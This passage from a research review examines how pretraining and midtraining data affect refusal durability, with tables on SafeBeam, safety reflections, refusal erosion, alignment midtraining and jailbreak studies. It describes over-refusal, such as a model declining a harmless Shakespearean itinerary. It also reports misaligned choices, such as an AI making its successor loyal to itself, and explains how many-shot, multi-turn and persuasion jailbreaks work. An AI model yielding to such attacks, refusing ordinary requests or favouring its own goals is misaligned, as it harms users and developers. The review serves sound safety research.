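They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixes and gave them nearly the same instruction tuning, including refusals. All the models then had low attack success rates, and differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems.

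| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8 |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, plus tags and a safer way of generating text | 8.4 |

Training only on safe documents gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The 5-point difference could also be ordinary variation between pretraining runs. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain that way, and suggests that safety data in pretraining can make later refusal training more durable.

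The table doesn't show which kind of data is most useful, because each row adds to the one before. Moral education lowered the rate by 5 points when it was added last, but it might have had a larger or smaller effect if the refusals had not been added first. The later rows also contain more safety data in total.

O'Brien and colleagues tested these models and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones. Filtering did work for their own models, and they speculate that this is because it targeted precise scientific facts, which come from a small number of documents and so can be kept out. A tendency to go along with harmful requests may be harder to filter, since it doesn't depend on particular facts and a model could acquire it from ordinary helpful text.

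The evidence on over-refusal is also mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. Li, Tang and colleagues, who developed the safety reflections described earlier, later tested SafeLM, the public model from Maini's project. It gave helpful answers to 89% of ordinary requests, compared with 94% for their own baseline. It refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, partly on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. The two models differed in their instruction tuning, so the pretraining data may not be the cause.

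### Tags and SafeBeam

The last row of the table combines tags with a text generation method called Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam). The tag is a special token that Maini and colleagues inserted at random positions in harmful documents, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token. A perfect predictor would give it a probability of about 5% in the middle of a harmful document and almost zero in a safe one, so the tag's probability works as a built-in estimate of harm.

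Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, and repeatedly extends the most likely ones. SafeBeam adds a check for the tag. With k beams, each step works as follows:

1. Extend each beam y with each of its N most likely next tokens t, which gives kN candidates y′.
2. Calculate each candidate's total log-probability, log p(y′) = log p(y) + log f(t | y), where f is the model's prediction.
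3. Look one token ahead and calculate f(τ | y′), the probability that the tag τ would come next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Keep the k most likely candidates from the other half.

At the end, SafeBeam returns the most likely remaining answer. Here is one step with invented numbers, two beams and four candidates.

| Candidate | Log-probability | Tag probability |
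|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.040 |
| B | −1.3 | 0.001 |
| C | −1.6 | 0.030 |
| D | −2.9 | 0.002 |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. SafeBeam discards A and C because of their tag probabilities and keeps B and D, even though D is much less likely than A.

SafeBeam judges candidates relative to each other, so it always discards half of them. If they all continue a harmful answer, it keeps the ones that look least harmful. If they are all harmless, it may discard the best one for no benefit. It also takes more computation, since the model has to look ahead from all kN candidates, not just the k that survive. It only works if the provider controls how the model generates text, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

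Maini and colleagues also compared teaching the tag in pretraining with teaching it only in instruction tuning. After mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model taught early and 30% for the model taught late. They conclude that a model must learn the tag early to retain it through later training. But the late-taught model had standard pretraining, so it apparently lacked the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education, which alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Compared with models that had the same kind of pretraining data but no tags, early tags lowered the rate by about 12 points and late tags by about 9. Early tags still look better, especially in relative terms, but much of the 22-point gap probably comes from the other data.

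### Harmful data that makes correction easier

Harmful text might be useful even without rewriting. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs to see enough toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to correct later.

The argument starts from the idea that a neural network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions in its activations. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

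Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

An entanglement of 0 means the feature is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares a direction with another feature. If toxicity is highly entangled, suppressing it will also disturb something unrelated. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell sharply as researchers added more examples of it.

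They then pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. As their share grew, the base models produced more toxic text but also became better at detecting toxicity. Linear probes were on average only about 1 percentage point more accurate on the model with 25% forum data than on the model with none, though more components of the 25% model reached high accuracy.

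Li, Chen and colleagues steered each model away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 of these components while it generated text. With strong steering, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of forum data increased. They report that combining forum data with steering balanced low toxicity and general ability better than SFT or DPO.

This supports the view that pretraining data affects how well later correction works, and it could help explain why Maini and colleagues got a poor result from safe documents alone. But toxic language is a different problem from compliance with harmful requests, and steering has to run every time the model generates text. The amount of clean text was fixed, so the models with the most forum data also trained on up to 28% more text in total, which may have improved their probes. Rewritten documents worked better than unmodified ones in Maini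 and colleagues' experiments, so a model may be able to learn what is harmful without seeing it in its original form.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues asked whether it would be better to start later. They suggested that safety data added very late might have only a superficial effect, while data added very early might hurt general ability before the model has learned the basics.

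They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Each model trained only on safe documents at first, then on a mix that included the safety data from Maini and colleagues for the rest of pretraining.

| Start of safety interventions | Tokens of safe-only data first (billions) | Tokens of the mix with safety data (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 |
| 20% | 120 | 480 |
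| 60% | 360 | 240 |
| Never | 600 | 0 |

Sam and colleagues pretrained one set of models on rewritten documents, refusals and tags, and another set without the tags. They tested the models right after pretraining, after instruction tuning with safety examples, and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. They also attacked each model with adversarial suffixes made specifically for it. The next table gives the safest times to start adding safety data, under ordinary decoding (sampling from the ten most likely tokens) and under SafeBeam.

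| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, the base model trained without the safety data was the least safe, which agrees with the poor result for safe documents in the earlier experiment. The differences between start times were clearest after mathematics fine-tuning, where starting at 0% also did fairly well. So for a model that will be trained further, the evidence favours introducing safety data in roughly the first fifth of pretraining.

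SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the tag, and a model that has seen more tagged text should predict the tag better. A linear probe also separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had tags from the beginning, but those models weren't the safest under ordinary decoding. Cao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models could still recognise harm after they had stopped refusing.

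With SafeBeam, models that started safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were much more robust to suffix attacks than the model that had it from the start, even though that model was the safest on plain requests. Sam and colleagues call this surprising. Developers therefore can't choose a start time by testing plain requests alone.

Over-refusal changed little. Under ordinary decoding, the models that started on safety data earlier complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests but gave more helpful answers when they complied.

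Sam and colleagues drew different conclusions in the two versions of their paper. In the first, from January 2026, they conclude that introducing the interventions earlier generally makes models more robust. This is a loose summary even of that version's results, since they sometimes count a start at 60% as early. In the second, from February, they conclude that the best start depends on the decoding method. For ordinary decoding, it is after an initial period of safe-only data, and for SafeBeam, it is the beginning. This fits the results better, and a developer using ordinary decoding who read only the first version might start too soon.

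Neither version isolates timing, because a later start also means less safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the safety mix for 2.5 times as many tokens as the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the second version they respond that the results aren't monotonic. If only the amount mattered, and more were always better, starting at 0% would always have been best.

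The reply rules out the simplest explanation based on the amount of safety data, but not every such explanation. A model of this size might do best with a moderate amount, wherever it comes in pretraining. More practice with the tag would also produce SafeBeam's pattern of results on plain requests, even if timing had no effect. The suffix results are better evidence against a pure effect of amount, because the model with the most safety data did worse on that test than two models with less.

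The experiment also can't separate the benefit of starting safety data early from the benefit of having it at the very end of pretraining. Once the safety data started, it continued until the end, so no model saw it early and then went back to ordinary text. The error bars come from sampling answers from the same model five times, so they don't measure how much a second pretraining run would have differed.

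A direct test of order would place the same safety documents in the first, middle or last part of pretraining. One run at this scale took 32 processors about six to seven days, or roughly $10,000 at $2 per processor-hour. Nine runs, three for each placement, would cost about $90,000, a lot for a university group but little for a large developer.

### Why safe data may not be enough

All of these methods try to control what the model reads. Li, Tang and colleagues argue that this can't be enough, because a model can infer harmful information from harmless text. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them labelled unsafe.

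Statements in this world can go from drug to outcome or from outcome to drug. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless because it warns about a side effect. The model should refuse the reverse question, which drug would cause heart failure, because the answer could help someone hurt another person. For safe outcomes, both directions are allowed. The researchers can remove every harmful statement from the training data and test whether the model can still infer the answers.

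They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, taught them to refuse the harmful questions, and then attacked the models. All of the models refused direct requests.

| Pretraining data | Success with a forced opening (%) | Success after benign fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
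| All text about unsafe outcomes removed | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Removing the harmful statements wasn't enough. The model had learned from the warnings which drugs cause which unsafe outcomes, and from the safe examples how to reverse such a statement, and it could combine the two.

Removing everything about unsafe outcomes closed that route, but general accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of this loss probably comes from the test's questions about harmful side effects. If these made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong, accuracy would fall to about 49% even if the model did as well as before on the other questions. The drop therefore reflects the effect of losing the warnings, and is only weak evidence of wider damage to the model.

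This may also explain why filtering worked better for O'Brien and colleagues. They removed a narrow topic almost entirely, including much of its harmless content, and little in their general tests depended on it. With the invented drugs and Kimi's coding skills, by contrast, the model needs much of the same knowledge for legitimate work.

### Safety reflections

Li, Tang and colleagues published their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, in June 2026. It leaves the original text of the documents unchanged and adds the running safety verdicts described earlier. A small classifier judges each passage of up to 100 words and names the type of harm if it is unsafe. An end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict teaches the model to stop. Each verdict applies to the text just before it, so the method works with ordinary decoding. The tags used by Maini and colleagues appear at random positions,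 sometimes before the harmful part, and need SafeBeam to have their full effect.

In MedSafetyWorld, forced openings succeeded much less often when the model had learned reflections in pretraining as well as in SFT. They succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 44.2% when it had learned reflections only in SFT. In a harder version of the world, where each harmful answer takes an extra step of reasoning, the rates were 16.8% and 64.2%.

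In the more realistic 1.7-billion-parameter models, by contrast, adding reflections only during SFT gave most of the protection against both adversarial suffixes and forced openings.

| Stage with reflections | Suffix attack success, DirectHarm4 (%) | Suffix attack success, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| SFT only | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 |

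Reflections in pretraining alone did not help on one set of requests and seemed to do harm on the other. Combined with reflections in SFT, they roughly halved the attack success rate on the first set and cut it by more than three-quarters on the second. As with forced openings, early safety data seems to help only if later training includes similar data. The results of Maini and colleagues and of Sam and colleagues are consistent with this, because their models with refusals in pretraining also had refusals in instruction tuning.

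Part of the benefit seems to come from better judgement of harm. The model with reflections in both stages caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that had them only in SFT, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Its general ability was about the same as the baseline's.

Reflections don't reliably protect open-weight models against fine-tuning. When the provider mixed 30 of its own SFT examples into the customer's data and made each answer begin with a reflection, attack success was 0% after mathematics fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out both measures, and without them the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. A short round of fine-tuning can remove even a habit that the model practised throughout pretraining.

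Pretraining on reflections may also matter less in larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and those trained on reflections in both pretraining and SFT had the lowest attack success rate at every size. But the models that learned reflections only in SFT rapidly got better at recognising unsafe text as size increased. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a large model might get most of the benefit from reflections in only a later part of pretraining, which would also save much of the labelling work.

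## The last data before instruction tuning

Sam and colleagues left open how much of the benefit comes from having safety data at the very end of pretraining. Changing the end takes much less training than changing the start, because a developer can take an existing base model, train it on a little more text and continue with the usual pipeline.

The effect of such a change might not show up straight away. Developers usually test refusal, instruction-following and general ability after SFT, and treat two models with similar scores as interchangeable, but the models could still lose their refusal behavior at different rates in later training stages.

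### Six branches of one model

*Similar Models Learn Differently*, by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), looks for this effect in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The researchers took a saved copy from about 49 billion tokens into pretraining and made six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text:

- educational web text
- web text chosen with a different quality filter
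- normative discussion, such as rules for model behaviour and surveys of people's values
- safety text, which pairs harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text.

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This rule matched a trained classifier on 97% to 99% of the answers they checked.

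After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. Refusal rates differed slightly across the six branches, and a joint test gives F = 3.3, just past the usual 5% threshold for six branches with three seeds each. But the safety branch started slightly below the web branch, so a higher starting refusal rate can't explain the later results.

### Erosion and protection

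Let R(θ) be the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ refuses. For a branch c, refusal erosion is the drop over a later training stage:

E(c) = R(θ_c after SFT) − R(θ_c after the later stage).

Protection is the erosion that a branch avoids, compared with the web branch:

P(c) = E(web) − E(c).

DPO took the web branch from 89.5% to 57.3%, an erosion of 32.2 points, and the safety branch from 88.2% to 64.2%, an erosion of 24.0 points. The protection is the difference between the two erosions, 8.2 points. The final gap between the branches is only 6.9 points because the safety branch started 1.3 points lower.

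The next table also includes a branch that went straight from the saved copy to SFT, with no extra text.

| Harmful requests | Erosion, no extra text (points) | Erosion, web text (points) | Erosion, safety text (points) | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
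| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About two-thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe requests. Extra web text also reduced erosion somewhat, so some of the safety branch's advantage over the branch with no extra text comes from more pretraining.

The kind of text mattered, but safety text was not the only kind that helped preserve refusal. Mathematics and the other web text gave no protection. Normative discussion gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch probably wasn't just copying refusals from its documents. Synthetic educational text, written by a language model, helped considerably on XSTest but only slightly on AdvBench. After DPO, the branch trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety branch (p = 0.59). Nobody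 has explained why this text would protect refusal.

How the protection works is also unclear. In the one seed that Lu and colleagues examined, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same relative amount, about 0.17%. The difference between the branches therefore probably lies in the curvature of the loss or the direction of the change. A probe based on the refusal direction did not clearly separate the two branches either.

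### The same text in the opposite order

The safety and web branches were trained on different text, so comparing them tests the effect of content. To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, using 500 million tokens of each. The safety text came last for one branch and first for the other. Both branches then went through the same SFT and DPO.

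| Harmful requests | Erosion, safety text last (points) | Erosion, safety text first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The refusal rate fell 15 points less on average in the branch with safety text last, nearly twice the protection in the main comparison. The branch with safety text first lost slightly more refusal than the plain web branch. Training on 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text was enough to cancel its benefit, but training on 100,000 SFT examples was not.

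This is close to the direct test of order set out at the start. A fifth of the BeaverTails requests overlap with the sources of the safety text, but the other two sets barely overlap and still show gaps of 10 and 16 points. The three random seeds cover SFT, DPO and evaluation but not the extra pretraining, so the spread between seeds doesn't show how much repeating the extra pretraining would have changed the result.

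The test also stops short of jailbreaks. All three sets consist of plain harmful requests.

### Reinforcement learning and other checks

The protection also holds under GRPO. Lu and colleagues used it to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, going from almost no correct answers to about 59%. The web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. On a different arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involves safety, and the reward didn't score refusal. Their version of GRPO penalised drift from the SFT model. The Olmo 3 recipe omits that penalty, so the erosion could be larger there.

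The result also held for Pythia, an older open model of the same size. Under DPO, refusal in its web branch fell from 84.3% to 59.0%, while refusal in its safety branch started lower, at 79.6%, but ended higher, at 69.1%. When the preference data came from human votes instead of AI ratings, the protection shrank to 2.3 points, but that dataset was much smaller and reduced refusal in the web branch by only 9.1 points.

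### Where the protection fades

The 500 million tokens in the main experiment equaled about 1% of the tokens the model had trained on by then. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to copies of OLMo 2 that were further along in training, the protection shrank.

| Tokens before the extra text | Extra text as a share of these | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
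| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

(The 9.1 figure covers the full sets of requests, including those that overlap with the safety text.) Shrinking the extra text for the 49-billion-token copy had a similar effect. With 50 million tokens, protection was still clear, but with 5 million there was almost none.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the share of training matters. If so, a developer would need a lot of safety text. One per cent of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 59 billion tokens, more than half the number in its midtraining stage.

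That may be too pessimistic, because safety text also had less loss to prevent in the mature copies. At 49 billion tokens, the web branch refused an average of 57% of harmful requests after DPO. At 4 trillion, it still refused 85%, so it can't have lost more than 15 points. If safety text had prevented a quarter of that loss, as it did before, it would have saved at most about 4 points. The measurements are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points at 504 billion tokens, so a small benefit would be hard to tell from none.

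The retained refusals also had drawbacks. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's on harmless or borderline requests and 11.3 points less on openly toxic ones, so it kept unnecessary refusals at least as well as useful ones. In Pythia, by contrast, over-refusal ended up the same in both branches, so this drawback may be avoidable. The safety branch of OLMo 2 also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

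A more serious problem for developers concerned with harm is that the two branches showed at most a weak difference when a classifier scored their answers for harmfulness. A model with 1 billion parameters may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful, in which case extra refusals prevent little harm. An attack success rate based on harmful answers might therefore have shown hardly any benefit from the safety text.

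### Alignment midtraining

Several groups have used the end of pretraining for a broader purpose than teaching refusal. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) define alignment midtraining as further training of a base model on documents that contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour. It generally comes before SFT and RL, and the documents aren't formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. The hope is that the model will learn principles from the documents and apply them in situations its later training doesn't cover.

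Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models behave worse. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining, and measured how often each model picked the worse of two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals.

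The ordinary base model made the misaligned choice 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, equal to about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. The researchers wrote these documents around the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions for which they had written none. The difference remained after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with the added documents.

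Tice and colleagues then varied when models were trained on the documents. Some were trained on them throughout, for about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Others were trained on 500 million tokens, either during midtraining (the final 9% of base training) or in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. Adding the documents only late in training gave most of the benefit. After SFT and DPO, the misaligned rate was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in the last 1%.

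The late versions nearly matched the others with less than a tenth of the documents. This makes it more likely that late placement has a real advantage, although all the rates are so low that small differences between them mean little. Documents about badly behaved AI also had a lasting effect only when they came late. A model trained on them throughout made fewer misaligned choices after SFT and DPO than the ordinary model, which Tice and colleagues can't fully explain.

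These questions concern an AI's own conduct, whereas a jailbreak concerns what a user can get it to do, and the two may depend on different training. The SFT data contained 150,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse and toxic requests, yet the model with good examples made misaligned choices slightly more often after SFT and DPO than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data.

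### Two per cent of conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues tested how well a midtrained preference persists when later training data conflicts with it. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk can follow a charter, which divides the work by fixed rules, or hire the cheapest crew. Their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then went through ordinary SFT, then trained on 8,192 example assignments.

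In the basic version, the crew the charter required was always the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the clerk cared about the charter or the price. In the conflict version, the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the required one in 164 of the examples, or 2%. The test used new cases in which the required crew wasn't the cheapest.

| Midtraining documents | Followed the charter, no conflicting examples (%) | Followed the charter, 2% conflicting examples (%) |
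|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90 | 13 |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89 | 17 |

The comparison with unrelated text matters because the conflicting examples also changed the model trained on that text. The effect of midtraining shrank from 53 points to 8, and using more than five times as many charter documents barely helped.

The result is less strange than the figure of 2% makes it look, because an example in which both rules give the same answer doesn't train the model to prefer either one. Only the 164 conflicting examples in this last stage were therefore relevant to the choice, and all of them favoured price.

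Midtraining held up better in the other direction. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and still did so 46% of the time after training in which 2% of examples favoured the charter. After the same training, the model with unrelated midtraining did so only 9% of the time. Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting data reversed the preference in both directions, but the model that had read about profit-seeking clerks still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, by 46% to 38%. They ran most conditions only once, so the asymmetry could be due to chance. It could also reflect the model's existing general preference for low prices.

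In conversation, the overridden model still answered questions about the charter's rules and endorsed them about as well as the model that followed them. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing. In either case, a developer who only asks a model about its principles would miss the change.

Baines and colleagues tested refusal only as a side check, in which charter midtraining left harmful answers close to the baseline, so the lesson for jailbreaks is by analogy. Midtraining seems unlikely to stop an attacker who can fine-tune a model on examples of compliance, which fits how easily Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2. It has a better chance of withstanding later training that doesn't address refusal, the case Lu and colleagues studied. Even there the analogy is loose, since training on thousands of helpful answers to ordinary requests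 may slightly push the model toward answering everything.

Midtraining could also prepare a model for bad data that the developer expects. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120-billion-parameter model a new token that marks a setting where unsafe behaviour is allowed. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on other kinds of tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model given the same fine-tuning without the midtraining. The result did not hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting, one of the methods in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison, worked at least as well and needs no midtraining.

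### Harmful requests after midtraining

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, measured attack success directly. They had Qwen3 base models write documents and reasoning about harmful and ordinary prompts, covering what the user wants, which facts matter and what consequences an answer would have. The models then trained on about 200 million tokens of this text, a quarter of it from unsafe prompts. For comparison, the researchers midtrained other copies on Maini and colleagues' safety data and on Tice and colleagues' documents. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average attack success on seven tests, which include plain requests and jailbreak prompts.

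| Midtraining data | Attack success, half of SFT data on safety (%) | Attack success, no safety data in SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Maini and colleagues | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| Tice and colleagues | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5.5 | 7.6 |

This tests more directly what carries over from the work of Tice and colleagues. Their documents seemed to help when SFT also covered safety but gave no benefit otherwise, and the same was true at the other two model sizes. The apparent benefit may instead come from the SFT answers, because the models with borrowed midtraining data learned from answers written by a safety-midtrained model, while the model without midtraining learned from its own.

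The midtraining data from Zhao and colleagues did protect the model when SFT included no safety examples. But their SFT answers, even to ordinary requests, follow the same pattern of reasoning as the midtraining text. SFT may therefore have maintained this pattern without any harmful requests, which a standard SFT dataset wouldn't do.

In the same study, using the reasoning data for SFT gave an attack success rate of 22.8%, while using it for midtraining gave 7.5%. Order doesn't explain this difference, because the data came straight after pretraining in both cases. The difference must come from how the model trained on the data. One known difference is that the midtraining loss covers the prompts as well as the answers. The SFT figure is also a weak baseline, since another SFT dataset in the study, also written by the base model, gave 10.8%.

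When Zhao and colleagues removed the safety prompts and rewards from RL, the final safety score fell by 13.2 points for the plain base model and by only 1.4 for the midtrained one. The plain model had no earlier safety training to lose, so its larger drop mostly shows that it needed RL to learn safety, and doesn't measure erosion as defined above.

The best comparison of early and late data on actual jailbreaks comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026). They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the text in line with a written set of values. One 3-billion-parameter model had these reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another had the same reflections only in the final stretch. Both models were trained on the same tokens overall and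 had the same SFT.

On eight jailbreak tests, which included role play, adversarial suffixes and a method that keeps rewriting a request, the early and late versions both did better than models without reflections. The late version matched or slightly beat the early one. On moral dilemmas, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. Timing therefore seems to affect refusal under attack and choices about values differently, so a developer who wants to improve both may need data at both points. Minder and colleagues trained each version once, and they gave the late version the annotated documents twice, although the second time it learned only from the reflections.

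All of these models became less resistant to attack after further training. After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Training on reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% in every model.

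## Prompts in several steps

Most of the attacks measured so far use a single message. A user can also work toward a harmful request over several turns, or put many examples before it, and models that refuse the direct request often comply. Each kind of prompt can be explained by what the training data contained, whatever order it came in. The prompts may also exploit the order of training, since they seem to get around a late habit of refusal by drawing on earlier ones.

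### Many examples in one prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, which Dai and Patel studied, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and then asks a new one. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Models acquire this ability in pretraining, since predicting the next token of a document often means continuing a pattern in it.

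Anil and colleagues, who identified the attack, found that its strength follows a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the result on the finished assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. If p is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, then roughly

−log p = C · n^(−α),

where C and α are positive constants. The left side shrinks as n grows, so the harmful answer becomes steadily more likely.

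*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models this kind of learning with Bayes' theorem, as if the model inferred from the examples which task it faces. A much simplified version shows why refusal training may only delay the attack. Suppose the model has to settle between two kinds of assistant, one that complies and one that refuses. Then

odds of complying after n examples = starting odds × λⁿ,

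where λ is how many times likelier each example is to come from the complying assistant. With invented starting odds of 1 to 10,000 and λ = 2, complying becomes the likelier outcome after 14 examples. If more safety training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 100,000, it takes 17. Real models change more gradually than this, but the same problem arises whenever safety training lowers the starting odds and leaves λ alone.

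Llama 3.1 8B had been through instruction tuning and preference training before these tests, so those stages evidently didn't remove its tendency to continue a harmful pattern, as in Olmo 3.1. Developers wouldn't want to remove in-context learning, because users depend on it whenever they show a model the format they want. Teaching refusal earlier wouldn't obviously help, since the model would still learn from the rest of its pretraining to continue patterns.

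### Harmless-looking turns

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over a conversation. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, an explainer from the US Government Accountability Office, describes attackers who shift the focus in small, seemingly benign steps and so avoid a direct request that might trigger a safeguard.

Instruction tuning probably contributes to this weakness. A chat model predicts each answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. The conversations used for tuning rarely show an assistant that helps for several turns and then refuses, so a refusal becomes unlikely after several helpful answers, much as it does after a forced opening.

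The safety data may leave another gap if it consists mostly of single requests, each paired with a refusal or a helpful answer, because the model then learns to judge one request at a time. Requests that are each acceptable alone can add up to something harmful. *TRACE* (2026) cites two benchmarks as evidence that safety on each turn doesn't guarantee safety over a whole conversation.

Closing the first gap requires example conversations in which the assistant changes course after helping, and closing the second requires ones whose harm is visible only when the turns are read together.

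### Persuasion and commitment

Some prompts work on models much as they work on people. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion techniques from psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which was its company's strongest model. All three had reasoning switched on.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each technique, they wrote one prompt that used it and one control prompt. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. A language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73.

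| Technique | Compliance, control (%) | Compliance, with the technique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier, related request first) | 47 | 83 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 |
| Average | 35.3 | 51.3 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The control rates are high partly because a pilot had removed substances for which the models always refused or always complied, so 35.3% isn't an estimate of how often these models fail in general.

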